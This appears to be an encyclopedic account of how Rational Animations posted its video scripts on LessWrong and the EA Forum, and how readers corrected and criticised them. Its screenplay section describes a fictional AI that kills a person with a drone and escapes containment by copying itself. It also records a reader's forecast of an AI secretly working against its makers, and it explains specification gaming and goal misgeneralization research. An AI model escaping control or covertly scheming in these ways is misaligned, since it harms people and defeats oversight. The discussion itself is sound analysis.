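# Rational Animations' scripts on LessWrong and the EA Forum: publication, feedback and corrections

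## The channel's start and its first corrections, 2021–2022

Rational Animations is a studio that makes animated YouTube videos about the risks of advanced AI, rationality (how to reason and decide well) and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its co-founder and head scriptwriter, who also leads the studio, uses the public name "Writer" and runs its accounts on the discussion forums LessWrong and the EA Forum. The studio is now a US nonprofit. When it published a call for new board members, its channel had about 450,000 subscribers. All three of its directors were employees, and it wanted at least two who were not.

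LessWrong is a forum about rationality and AI, and the EA Forum is the main public forum of the effective altruism movement. Many LessWrong readers work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Writer has posted the studio's scripts on both forums since 2021, usually when the finished video came out. Only one draft script, a screenplay from 2023, is known to have been posted openly while the studio could still change it before animation.

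Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum are useful reviewers for a popularizer. The scripts condense papers and books into a few minutes for viewers who mostly won't read the originals, while the forums attract people who have read them and sometimes the people who wrote them. Comments on a draft can still change the narration, but YouTube does not let a channel replace a published video, so the studio can only make later corrections in a note beside it or in another video.

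### The introduction of May 2021

Writer and an animator started the channel in February 2021. Writer presented it to both forums on 30 May in *Introducing Rational Animations* (2021), and promised to crosspost relevant videos with either their scripts or a companion article better suited to forum readers. Writer did not promise to show anyone a script before publication. Writer also invited readers to suggest LessWrong articles for animation, and reported a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund that would pay for the animator's salary and equipment and a new narrator.

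The reception was cool, and the downvotes puzzled Writer because the comments seemed neutral to positive. On 6 June a reader called michaelchen suggested an explanation. He said the titles of the first animated videos, on Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy, did not show what the videos had to do with rationality. He had enjoyed those three but found the argument of a fourth weak. Its argument was that anyone who seeks the truth must at some point accept looking "cringe", and its only evidence was the embarrassment of admitting to an unfashionable hobby. michaelchen objected that a truth about oneself is a poor model for truths about the outside world.

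He then asked whether other people reviewed the scripts and gave honest feedback before the videos were made. If not, he recommended it, ideally with reviewers from both inside and outside the two communities. He was concerned, following Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that broad outreach is hard to reverse, so a badly put first message can hamper later efforts for years. On 18 June Writer thanked him and reported having done "the actionable thing" by changing the titles of the first two animated videos, but did not answer the question about review in that exchange. Two days later another reader, MichaelA, invited Writer to a new Slack workspace for people doing creative and communications work in effective altruism, partly so that Writer could get the kind of feedback michaelchen had suggested, and Writer joined.

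### The longtermism video

In the same month the studio released an animated introduction to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, narrated it. Writer's script follows an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the Virgo supercluster, with some ten trillion stars, could hold 10²³ people. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling it loses 100 trillion potential lives. Speeding up technology therefore looks enormously valuable, but preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, looks even more valuable. In the script, cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth as much as bringing technological progress forward by ten million years.

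The comparison rests on expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives counts as a hundred lives. Writer applied this to a "16% probability of human extinction", attributed to the philosopher Toby Ord, and told viewers to multiply 0.16 by the number of future lives to see how much humanity is losing in expectation.

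Readers on the EA Forum found two mistakes in that figure. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Writer had left out the time period and referred only to extinction, but existential catastrophe also includes a collapse of civilization or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

Readers pointed out the two errors one at a time. A reader named Fin noticed the missing time period, but he too described the figure as a chance of extinction. Writer added a clarification to the video's YouTube description that gave the time period but still called the figure a chance of extinction. MichaelA then supplied replacement wording. He wrote that the estimate was for "an existential catastrophe (not just extinction) this century (not across all time)" and that Ord's figure for extinction alone might be lower.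 Writer pasted the wording into the description with links to explanations of the term.

The script could be corrected to say roughly that if there is a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, as Toby Ord estimates, then the expected loss is one sixth of the value that such a catastrophe would destroy. The second half of the sentence has to change too, because existential catastrophes include dystopias in which people go on living, so a count of lives that never happen no longer measures the whole loss. Writer never made this change, and the copies on both forums still have the 16% sentence as Miles read it. Someone who reads the script there without reading the comments or the video's description will take away the wrong claim.

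MichaelA thought the errors were minor and did not expect them to put anyone off longtermism. The argument still holds, because with a future of 10²³ people at stake, it makes little difference whether the probability is 16% or a few points lower. The mistake reflects less well on the studio's checking, since the figure is the best-known number in Ord's book and at least one well-informed outsider, the narrator, had already seen the script. MichaelA advised asking a few more people to review, or making one person responsible for an especially thorough reading, so that each reviewer did not leave the job to the others.

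One reader had to pause the video to work out where the ten million years came from, and guessed that it rested on two unstated assumptions, that civilization lasts about a billion years and that it reaches its full size quickly compared with ten million years. The arithmetic works, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. The same reader then looked up Bostrom's paper and found the claim easier to follow there, because Bostrom mentions that galaxies last billions of years just before making it. A commenter on LessWrong disliked the phrases "lives lost" and "lives saved" for people who would never come to exist, and thought the wording drew on the emotional weight of real deaths.

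That complaint is close to the dispute over person-affecting views, which hold that only people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, count morally. Near the end of the script, Writer defined the view roughly this way and concluded that someone who holds it should value faster progress and lower existential risk about equally. Writer's reasoning, however, covered only people alive now and their chance of very long and good lives. One reader sympathetic to such views noticed the shift and objected that some versions also count people not yet born. Another argued that the conclusion did not follow, because the script left out how much difference extra work on each goal would make and how many people were already doing it. MichaelA made the simplest objection, that eight billion people have an ordinary interest in avoiding death or a collapse, which is a reason to prevent catastrophe whether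 or not technology later extends their lives.

The objection is sound, and it weakens the script's claim that on a person-affecting view all the benefit comes from hastening transformative technology. MichaelA did not think it central enough to need a note on the video, but Writer was sad not to have thought of it independently. Writer replied that "one easy thing I could do is to post scripts in advance" on either forum and ask for feedback, since messaging people one by one was slow and tiring. Writer then edited the reply to add the Slack group as another option. When another reader suggested the press team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, Writer wanted to send scripts there too, especially those closely tied to the movement.

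Writer did not accept every criticism. A reader who had introduced dozens of people to longtermism reported that astronomical numbers make some of them suspicious and bore others, and that smaller numbers would make the point just as well. Writer answered that a YouTube script has to be as interesting as possible while staying correct, and that more engagement was worth more criticism. But Writer admitted that safety and engagement seemed to conflict and that it would take time to work out how to combine them.

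### What Writer changed in 2021

The most probing comment under the longtermism video was mostly about the channel's earlier videos. The commenter could not tell from watching them whether the content was "legitimate science or buzzfeed-level rigour", and feared that the channel would attract the wrong people to effective altruism and repel the right ones. Writer called this the most useful criticism so far and conceded part of it, saying that the video about truth and cringe was based mostly on intuition and prior knowledge and was never meant to be rigorous.

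Later Writer listed the changes that had followed from the feedback and from some independent thinking:

- new thumbnails, without the clickbait feel of the old ones
- the new titles, already in place for some weeks
- a cover image without the arm that had appeared in it (MichaelA had thought the red writing on the arm looked cut into the skin)
- a channel description with no mention of effective altruism
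- one fewer old Minecraft video on public view

All five items respond to points readers had raised, but they concern presentation, and none changes a claim made in a video. Along with the change to the description, Writer adopted a policy of associating the channel with effective altruism and LessWrong as little as possible for the time being, so that a weak video would do less damage to either. The only responses to the June comments on argument and fact were the note about Ord's estimate and an updated link to a newer version of a philosophy paper, both in the video's description. The list did not include the truth-and-cringe argument, which two readers had found unconvincing.

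### Grabby aliens

The next scripts with a substantial record of comments explain a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Writer posted them on LessWrong on 22 September and 9 November 2021, according to LessWrong's *Grabby Aliens* page. Both were posted with finished videos, so Writer had not used the idea, then a few months old, of posting scripts in advance.

Hanson starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared very early. He assumes that life must pass several "hard steps", each very unlikely in any given period, before a civilization arises. If many steps are needed and some habitable planets last for trillions of years, most civilizations should arise long after ours. He explains this apparent earliness by proposing that some civilizations become "grabby", meaning they expand at a good fraction of the speed of light, visibly change what they occupy, and last a long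 time. Once they have taken every habitable planet, no new civilization can arise, so any civilization on an unclaimed planet must be early.

One correction concerned the date of the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop dead matter from turning into civilizations that spread through space. In *Robin Hanson's Grabby Aliens model explained*, Writer credited Hanson with introducing the idea in 1996, but Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* is dated 15 September 1998. In a comment jokingly addressed to Hanson, Writer replied that Wikipedia dated the first version to 1996, and that the video's description now made this clear. The description of Rational Animations' *Humanity was born way ahead of its time* has a note giving 1998, but its opening lines and the posted script still give 1996. If Wikipedia was right about the first version, the script was not really wrong.

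Writer did revise the forum text, which had at first differed slightly from the narration, to match it exactly. Writer may also have left the known errors in to keep the text faithful to the finished video, since a posted script served as a transcript and corrections went in the video's description. At least one error remains without a note, where the script gives 10⁻²⁰ as one in ten quintillion instead of one in a hundred quintillion.

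One reader's objection did not hold up. The script estimates the number of hard steps partly from the 1.1 billion years that Earth will remain habitable, and the reader commented that the Sun's brightening has nothing to do with evolution. But in the model, on planets where life completes all the steps in time, each step takes as long on average as the time left over. Dividing a habitable span of about 5.4 billion years by 1.1 billion gives 4.9 periods. One of these is the time left over, which leaves 3.9 steps, the script's figure. The commenter later withdrew the quantitative part of the objection and linked to an explanation.

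The most forceful criticism was of Hanson's paper. Steven Byrnes, reviewing the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2021, argued that the paper's model relies on two incompatible attitudes. People are supposed to be surprised that humanity is early among all civilizations, and to revise their beliefs accordingly, but not to be surprised that they are early among all the humans who will ever live. He argued that the same reasoning applies to the second case, and applies more strongly if humanity goes on to fill millions of galaxies. One defender replied that everyone is unusual in some respects, and that a theory can explain one oddity without explaining them all. Byrnes found the video "lovely and well-crafted" and faithful to the paper, but he thought it in effect endorsed a deeply flawed paper, and he voted against including the post in the review's selection.

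Writer reported this source accurately but left out the case against it, whereas the earlier error over Ord's number had misreported a source. The second script states the contested assumption, that humanity's date can be treated as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise, but does not mention that anyone disputes it. It tells viewers that to reject the model strongly, they must deny that humanity is early or find a much better explanation. Writer did not amend either script in response to Byrnes.

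### The scripts of 2022

In 2022 the studio adapted *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this century the most consequential in history. There is no known public draft of the script, and no known factual correction to it. In the surviving exchange from the weeks after the video's release, Writer asked a reader who had criticized Miles's audio what exactly seemed off.

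By then Writer was no longer the only author. Writer's LessWrong comments describe the grabby aliens script as Writer's own work and *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* as mostly Matthew Barnett's. Barnett also wrote the first draft of *Could a single alien message destroy us?*, which was posted on 25 November 2022 and warns that merely listening for alien signals could endanger humanity. Writer restructured and cut the draft before production and credited Barnett in the post, so two people had worked on the script before animation, though forum readers had not reviewed it. An edit note in the post records one change of wording, from "not net-positive" to "very risky", which is a weaker claim because an activity can be very risky and still do more good than harm.

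## Recruiting scriptwriters and paying for criticism, 2022–2023

In September 2022 Rational Animations had just hired nine animators, after one person had animated all its earlier videos. Writer now wanted more people to write scripts, and over the next thirteen months tried a contest, then a hiring call and, for one screenplay, cash payments to critics.

### The script contest

Writer announced the contest on 15 September in *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (2022), offering $5,000 for a script of at most 2,500 words. A winner could also expect a credited animated video and possibly a job as a scriptwriter. Scripts had to relate to longtermism, though Writer was willing to make exceptions for outstanding ones. The channel had published only explainers so far, but entrants could also submit a short story or an anime episode. Writer expected to choose zero to four winners, perhaps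 more. Anyone who suggested an existing text that the studio used unchanged would get $500, unless Writer was already considering it.

The announcement gave eight pieces of advice, in order of importance:

1. Give sources for any claim.
2. Concentrate on the few points that a solid understanding of the topic depends on.
3. Explain instead of simplifying, for viewers who are very smart but don't know the topic.
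4. Be concise.
5. Tell stories and use concrete details.
6. Don't start with something boring.
7. Challenge viewers' assumptions, if the topic lends itself to that.
8. Find new angles on old topics, without forcing them.

The 2021 video about truth and cringe would have failed the first test because it was based mostly on intuition. The grabby aliens scripts would have passed it, even though they left out the case against Hanson's model. The list does not require scriptwriters to look for objections.

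Entrants sent their scripts by email and could also publish them on either forum. In November 2022, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell posted a complete script as a comment. It defends utilitarianism, the view that we should promote the well-being of all sentient beings and count everyone's interests equally. Chappell argues that if six people did not know which of them would be pushed in front of a trolley to save the other five, all would agree to the push, because it raises each one's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. He answers the standard objections as an advocate would, and describes rival views as protecting the privileges of the status quo. No reader replied. The script was a contest entry, and there is no sign that the studio ever used it.

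A reader named William Kiely thought the prize was too small. He argued that scripts mattered more than animation. He preferred the studio's video promoting the book *What We Owe the Future* to one by Kurzgesagt, a much-watched channel, because he thought the studio's script was better. He also pointed out that entrants had to discount the prize by their chance of winning. Someone who spent forty hours on a script and had a one-in-ten chance would earn an expected $500, or $12.50 an hour. Even the best entry could earn nothing, because Writer might not choose a winner.

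Writer had the same concern but left the prizes unchanged, hoping that the video and the possible job would partly make up for it. Writer confirmed that the studio spent far less on scripts than on animation, and said the share for scripts would rise soon, though not drastically, to pay for more scriptwriters and, later, at least one fact-checker. In another comment during the contest, Writer listed a fact-checker among the contractors the studio might hire and said the studio's funding would last until at least about March.

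There is no public record that the studio hired a fact-checker. The June 2023 hiring call did not include the role, and when Writer later described how the studio checks its work, Writer mentioned several rounds of feedback on scripts and storyboards but no fact-checker.

The contest had a soft deadline of 15 October, which Writer later removed. By 28 November Writer had read every submission without choosing a winner, and had sent feedback to a small minority of entrants whose scripts seemed easy to bring up to standard. By October 2023, when someone asked about the result, there was one winner, whom Writer would name when the video came out, and another person had claimed a bonus prize.

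A winner's name appeared in May 2024, almost twenty months after the announcement, when Allen Liu and Writer posted the script of a video about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) and described it as "a winning submission". Liu was the script's main author and is probably the winner Writer had in mind in October. By then Liu had posted two other scripts for Rational Animations, on extreme poverty and on uploading minds, so the contest may also have brought the studio a regular writer.

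Writer and other members of the writing team gave Liu significant feedback. Outside reviewers also contributed, including people who wrote several of the works that the script cites. This is closer to a fact-check than any review known to have been done on the studio's earlier scripts. Authors are well placed to notice when a script misreports their work, but they are not the most likely people to argue against it.

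While prizes were still available, Writer also asked readers of both forums which videos the studio should make. Writer said the most useful answers would name a goal and argue for the video that served it best. A doctor suggested genetic enhancement and offered to check facts without pay. Another reader wanted a video about charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules. The studio released a video on the subject in February 2024, but it is unclear whether the suggestion led to it.

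### The hiring call of June 2023

By the following summer, the studio was most short of writers on AI safety, the subject it was making its highest priority. Writer (2023) reported in *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* that the studio had two consistently active writers and that only Writer was producing scripts on AI safety. The animation team was growing, so the studio would soon be able to publish much faster. Writer did not mind that most of the scriptwriters were inactive at any given time, but the new one had to be reliable.

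The job paid between 50 and 150 dollars an hour. At the top rate, Writer would limit the work to ten hours a week, at least for the first few months. Candidates would probably have a short interview and then start a trial period at full pay.

Having written well about AI safety would help an applicant "enormously". An education in mathematics, AI or AI safety would also help, and the AI safety education could come from something like the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, a reading course. Writer expected that other qualifications would help too.

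None of these was a requirement. The call did not ask for research or programming experience and mentioned no technical test. A good writing sample can show both that someone understands a subject and how clearly they explain it, but only to an evaluator who can spot mistakes. The studio had no other active AI safety writer, so Writer presumably did most of the evaluating.

The call also sought someone to write short videos on AI alignment and governance news, which Writer considered easier than writing long explainers. A third role, lead community manager, paid $25 to $50 an hour. The manager would help the channel's most enthusiastic followers study AI safety, for example through book clubs and weekly meetings.

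The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had assigned many of Rational Animations' videos to his students, commented that writing for the studio would probably do more good than many research jobs at effective altruist think tanks. A LessWrong reader thought more scriptwriters could improve the animation as well as the scripts. This reader had found many moments in the studio's adaptation of the essay "The Power of Intelligence" where the animation added little, and believed that more writers would have noticed them.

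Applications closed on 15 July. If the studio hired anyone, no announcement named them. In August it released *Will AI kill everyone?* (2023), an AI safety video that Writer had not scripted. The scriptwriter, who uses the name jai, adapted their own article. No record shows whether jai had applied.

### The draft screenplay and its bounties

In 2021 Writer first mentioned posting scripts in advance. On 26 October 2023 Writer asked readers of both forums to criticize an unfinished screenplay by Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost. It was a science-fiction comedy in several episodes, each showing AI going wrong in a more or less catastrophic way. The screenplay ran to 42 pages in a Google document, where readers could also leave comments.

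Its main characters, Brad and Dan, give careless instructions to their stolen prototype AI, usually called Bot. In the first episode, Bot plans to crash the American economy and buy the Federal Reserve. When told to stop a troll from posting comments, it takes over a military drone and kills him. Later it runs simulations containing conscious observers. It escapes from a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, by copying itself onto a phone through QR codes. Late in the story, the audience learns that Bot is a red-team bot, which its makers designed to misbehave.

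Writer offered three sizes of bounty:

- **500 dollars** for feedback that made the studio rework the story significantly, which meant rewriting at least two episodes from scratch.
- **100 dollars** for feedback that made the story more credible or more entertaining and led the studio to rewrite one episode or less. A comment that significantly improved credibility could earn this even if it required no change, and so could an insight that was useful only for future episodes.
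- **25 dollars** for any other minor change that the studio made, except corrections of grammar alone.

Writer admitted that the conditions were vague and promised to err on the side of paying too much, as in earlier offers on Bountied Rationality, a Facebook group where people pay each other for small tasks.

The size of each bounty depended mainly on how much the studio would rewrite, and only partly on how serious the mistake was. A reader who found a false claim that one new line could fix would get at most 100 dollars. The highest bounty also required the studio to agree that large parts of its story had to be removed. Still, paying for criticism gave readers a reason to work through 42 pages.

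### What readers criticized

The post drew six comments on LessWrong and none on the EA Forum. The clearest factual problem was the escape. One commenter doubted that a handful of QR codes could contain all of Bot's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training and needs to run. The arithmetic supports this doubt, because the largest standard QR code holds just under three kilobytes. A small language model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and would fill more than four million codes.

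A second commenter noted that the scene could work if Bot's full code were already on the internet, since the phone would then need only enough information to find it. But that would mean the people guarding Bot had left an enormous hole in their security. The commenter wanted them to have done a good job and overlooked one apparently minor thing, which would be more frightening and more persuasive to viewers who assume that a dangerous AI can simply be locked up.

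Two smaller mistakes were also easy to correct. The script was inconsistent about the AI's name, and one reader advised against calling it "GPT" because it was far more capable than the language models of that name. Another noticed that Bot goes to great trouble to make an event with a gorilla happen in real life so that there will be a video of it. Faking the video would be much easier for an AI with enough computing power to simulate conscious observers.

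The same reader objected more broadly that Bot often chooses complicated plans. It fires a missile at the troll when it could cut off his internet connection or disable his computer and phone, and it manipulates a man into delivering food when it could use a delivery app. The reader contrasted this with "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay the studio had released as an animation a month earlier. The essay imagines a device called the outcome pump, which grants wishes in ways the wisher may hate. Part of its lesson, the reader wrote, is that the easiest and surest path to a goal is not necessarily one that people would like.

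The objection is right about the food. The troll is a harder case, because he could buy another phone, and another commenter accepted that killing him was the most reliable way to stop the comments. But a missile strike would attract attention that might get Bot shut down. An AI's choice would depend on how much it values certainty and how far ahead it looks, so the scene is not simply an error. The script could have defended it with a few lines on why Bot rejects the gentler options.

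Two readers questioned whether an AI would take instructions so literally. One thought that language models had made this "alien genie" kind of failure much less likely, and predicted that by 2025 someone could ask Google's Gemini to stop a person's comments and it would install the right plugin on their website. The reader added that this did not mean humanity was safe in the long run, only that this joke might not work. The prediction was sound, since AI agents now do jobs of that kind from a single plain request.

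The other reader explained why the literalism seemed wrong. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might behave like Bot if it were rewarded whenever money reached a certain account. But a bot that follows spoken instructions needs common sense just to understand English, so it is arbitrary for it to miss the meaning of "tell us before you do anything drastic". This reader expected that in a real failure, the AI would learn a slightly wrong idea of what following instructions means, realize early that this conflicts with what people want, and secretly work against them. It would aim for a decisive victory rather than waste time on random chaos.

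This is a dispute about alignment, and the reader's alternative was also a forecast. Language models had weakened the case for an AI that misunderstands ordinary requests. The reader's version avoids that problem, since an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else. But it would be much harder to make funny, because an AI that hides its intentions until it can win gives the writers few small disasters to joke about.

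The late twist explains Bot's strange behaviour, but the same reader thought it ruined the message. If Bot's makers designed it to be adversarial, the story is about a dangerous experiment escaping. A typical viewer would conclude that nobody should build such things, and that an AI will turn out good if its makers try to make it good. The reader thought the second conclusion was false, and that this was the most important thing the rationalist community could tell the public. The reader expected that if AI does end the world, its creators will have been trying as hard as they could to align it.

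The story is accurate about AI, and researchers do train models to misbehave so that they can study them. People disagree about whether careful builders are likely to fail at alignment, but the criticism of the story holds either way, because the twist lets viewers blame everything on a decision most developers would say they'd never make. This was the most serious problem readers raised, and it was hard to fix. Without the twist, nothing in the story would explain Bot's literalism, and the writers would have had to rework Bot in most of the episodes. A change that large would have met the condition for the $500 bounty.

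Most of the remaining comments were about storytelling. The commenter who went through the draft episode by episode thought Dan was too cautious and knowledgeable to approve the order about the troll, and that Bot's plan for the economy went by too fast to convince anyone new to such ideas. Bot also seemed to hijack the drone "by magic", which gave sceptics no reason to believe an AI could do it. Two readers found the simulation episode confusing. One wanted a character to explain why things were going wrong, perhaps in a short monologue as nuclear weapons destroyed civilization. Another preferred to leave explanations to a companion podcast or talk show, so that the writers would not have to hold back.

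These suggestions conflict because, as one commenter pointed out, Writer had not told readers whom the series was for, how long the episodes would be, or whether accuracy mattered more than entertainment. Reviewers did not know if the studio wanted vivid pictures of doom or arguments that could withstand technical criticism, so they could not tell whether an implausible scene was a fault or an acceptable joke.

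Writer did not reply to any of the six comments. There is no public record that the studio paid a bounty or revised the screenplay, although it could have done both privately. There is also no record that it released the series, which is not among the videos Writer posted on the EA Forum up to January 2025 or among Writer's LessWrong posts from the following months. Frost stayed with the studio and later wrote the script for *RA x ControlAI video* (2025) with Andrea Miotti.

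## Scripts posted with finished videos, 2023–2026

Apart from the 2023 screenplay, every script Writer is known to have posted in these years came out with a finished video. In a typical post, Writer links to the video, introduces it in a few sentences, credits the scriptwriter and pastes the full narration. Some scripts still contain working notes. One has bracketed suggestions to the animators about what each shot might show, and another has a line stating the "objective" of the passage that follows. Writer seems to paste the studio's document rather than a transcript of the video.

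By the time readers see a script, Rational Animations has recorded the narration and drawn pictures to fit it. When the studio offered its services to outside clients in March 2024, it listed storyboarding, visual development, animation, and editing and compositing as separate jobs. Changing one sentence can mean bringing back the narrator, retiming the shots and redrawing any picture that shows the same mistake. The studio made only eight videos in 2024, so work on an old one would delay the next.

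A mistake in a December 2023 video was easier to fix. The video explains specification gaming, in which an AI meets its goal literally without doing what its designers wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The AI learned to flip the red block over. At the end of the video, Robert Miles recommends courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, and says the organization accepts applications on a rolling basis. In the posted script, a note in brackets after this claim reads "not true, corrected in-video".

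Someone probably noticed the error after Miles had recorded the line, when the studio could still put a correction on screen. No reader had pointed it out on either forum. Writer handled this error better than the 16% figure of 2021, because the correction appears beside the false sentence.

### The response in numbers

Writer published 20 posts on LessWrong from 27 September 2023 to 19 July 2025. Eighteen were for videos, and the other two were the request for criticism of the screenplay and the offer of services. Fifteen of the video posts were long enough to contain a script. The other three, which all adapt existing texts, take about a minute to read.

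As of July 2025, 11 of the 18 video posts had no comments. The other seven had 51 comments between them, and a third of those were about the video made with the campaign group ControlAI.

| Subject of the video | Comments | Points from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI progress (with ControlAI) | 17 | 100 |
| *That Alien Message* | 10 | 144 |
| Prediction markets | 9 | 23 |
| The GPT-2 accident | 7 | 70 |
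| Extreme poverty | 5 | 50 |
| S-risks | 2 | 53 |
| Looking inside neural networks | 1 | 45 |

Most of the 11 posts without comments attracted little attention. Their median score was 19 points, compared with 53 for the seven posts that had comments. One exception was *The King and the Golem*, an animated story, which got 70 points.

In November 2026, the LessWrong profile of Rational Animations' head writer showed one newer script, from August 2025, which brings the total to 19 posts for videos. The only later post was the call for board members.

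### What readers argued about

The three longest threads after the ControlAI one were about an alien message, prediction markets and GPT-2. None led to a factual correction.

Arthur Frost adapted *That Alien Message* (2024) from a story by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, the stars begin to flicker in a code, and a civilization of very clever people works out that slow-witted aliens are simulating its universe. The people secretly learn how to overpower the aliens, which takes them a million years, though only about three hours pass for the aliens. The people stand for a superhuman AI and the aliens for humanity. LessWrong readers mostly praised the script or asked about details, such as why most of the population goes into frozen sleep.

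The serious criticism came on the EA Forum, where a reader called titotal commented on Writer's post of *That Alien Message* (2024) that it was a fun story but "a really bad analogy for AI risk". The people in the story have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, while an AI has only the hardware that humans give it. titotal expected humans to have more computing power than the AI until it had already taken over part of the world. Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor, but thought the story helped people see why vastly superhuman AIs would be dangerous if misaligned. Both points hold, because the story can show what an enormous gap in ability would mean but gives no reason to expect one.

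The argument about the prediction markets video began with a joke. Prediction markets let people bet on whether something will happen, and the price estimates its probability. The video presents evidence that the estimates on Manifold, where people bet with play money called mana, are well calibrated, meaning events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. It then becomes an appeal to help Writer win Manifold's ranking for referring new users.

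One reader of Rational Animations' *Predicting the future with the power of the Internet* (2023) warned that silliness would attract silly users. Writer took this to mean people who bet badly, and replied that the users referred so far had made a total profit of 13,063 mana. Another reader asked how much the average trader had made. The total means little without that comparison, but Writer didn't answer. The only correction was to a summary that software had added to the script on the EA Forum. Writer corrected its description of mana as a "virtual currency", which Writer thought people could confuse with cryptocurrency.

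The GPT-2 script, mostly by jai, describes an accident at OpenAI in 2019. The company was training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. A coding error reversed the effect of the ratings, and the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. One reader pointed out that the only actual harm was that some content moderators were annoyed. Another thought viewers would miss the intended message. Writer found the YouTube comments "okayish", but admitted being used to worse ones under earlier videos.

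jai opens the script by stating that a researcher made a typo, but explains much later that OpenAI never published the exact details and that a deleted minus sign is only a plausible cause.

### Changes to adapted texts

When the studio adapts an essay or story, viewers may take the narration for the author's exact words. A reader asked whether it was a good idea to link the videos from a website of Yudkowsky's essays. Writer saw no problem, but explained which videos had changed the text. "The Power of Intelligence" and "Sorting Pebbles" follow the originals exactly. Writer notes any changes in the LessWrong post that accompanies the video.

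"The Parable of the Dagger", about a jester whose logic fails him, follows the original text almost word for word. The studio cut words such as "said" and "replied", which are redundant when viewers can see who is speaking. Writer kept "cried the jester in horror", partly to change as little as possible and partly so that viewers would realize the video came from a text they could read, but was not sure this was the right choice. The studio also added a short scene without narration at the end because Writer thought the video would be "way too sad" otherwise.

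The studio changed "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" in several places with Yudkowsky's approval, mainly because the original refers to other articles. The LessWrong post is too short to contain the altered essay, so finding every change requires comparing the narration with the original.

Frost changed *That Alien Message* so much that Writer posted the whole new text and noted that Yudkowsky had reviewed it. At the start of Yudkowsky's version, gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, while Frost just makes everyone "a fair bit smarter". Yudkowsky's review protects the story from distortion, but it would be less likely to produce an objection like titotal's, which applies to the idea behind the story.

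### The goal misgeneralization script

In January 2025 Writer posted a script about goal misgeneralization, a subject that many LessWrong readers know well. It occurs when an AI keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, even though its designers rewarded the right behaviour in training. This happens because more than one goal would have earned the reward. It differs from specification gaming, in which the reward itself is faulty, as with the Lego block.

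Rational Animations begins with evolution, which favoured genes that led to more offspring. Evolution gave people simpler drives, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, that used to help them have more children. People still have those drives, but contraception and plentiful ice cream have weakened or reversed their connection with having children.

The main example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. The agent had learned to move right, so when the researchers put the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the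 end of the level, often passing the coin on the way.

The script gets this central result right but presents it as a mystery, in which the researchers try to teach the agent to collect coins and "for some reason" it ignores them. Langosco and colleagues wanted to demonstrate this kind of failure and chose CoinRun for the purpose. This matters because the script also says that "this kind of stuff happens all the time with AI". AI systems often fail in unfamiliar settings, but most of those failures are not goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues warn that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples reveal little about how common it is.

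The script also makes it sound as if the agent ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. This may not mean that the agent had learned to pursue the coin, even weakly. In *CoinRun* (2023), other researchers trained an agent the same way and found that it overperformed by 3.63%. They suggested that it might have become better at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. The script's phrase "completely ignoring the coin" is therefore a reasonable simplification.

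The script's explanation of the remedy is harder to follow. According to the script, the researchers "just modified CoinRun" so that the coin's position varied, which broke the link between going right and winning. This merges two separate steps. Langosco and colleagues first moved the coin to test an agent they had already trained. They then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and found that doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. The script omits how little variety was needed, but it includes the more important point that designers can add the right variety only if they know what might go wrong.

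The script also simplifies by treating the agent as having one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave the highest value to being next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to its estimate. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept going right and went through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Omitting this is sensible in a short video, but the omission makes the script's advice to measure what an agent is "actually trying to do" sound easier to follow than it is.

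The clearest error is the script's definition of goal robustness, which says an agent has it if it keeps pursuing the same goal when its environment changes. By that definition the CoinRun agent has goal robustness, since it went right both in training and afterwards. So do humans, who liked sweet food in the Paleolithic and still do. Langosco and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with the *intended* goal. They define the failure as an agent earning little of the reward its designers chose because it acts capably as if it were pursuing a different goal. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise the failure is one of ability.

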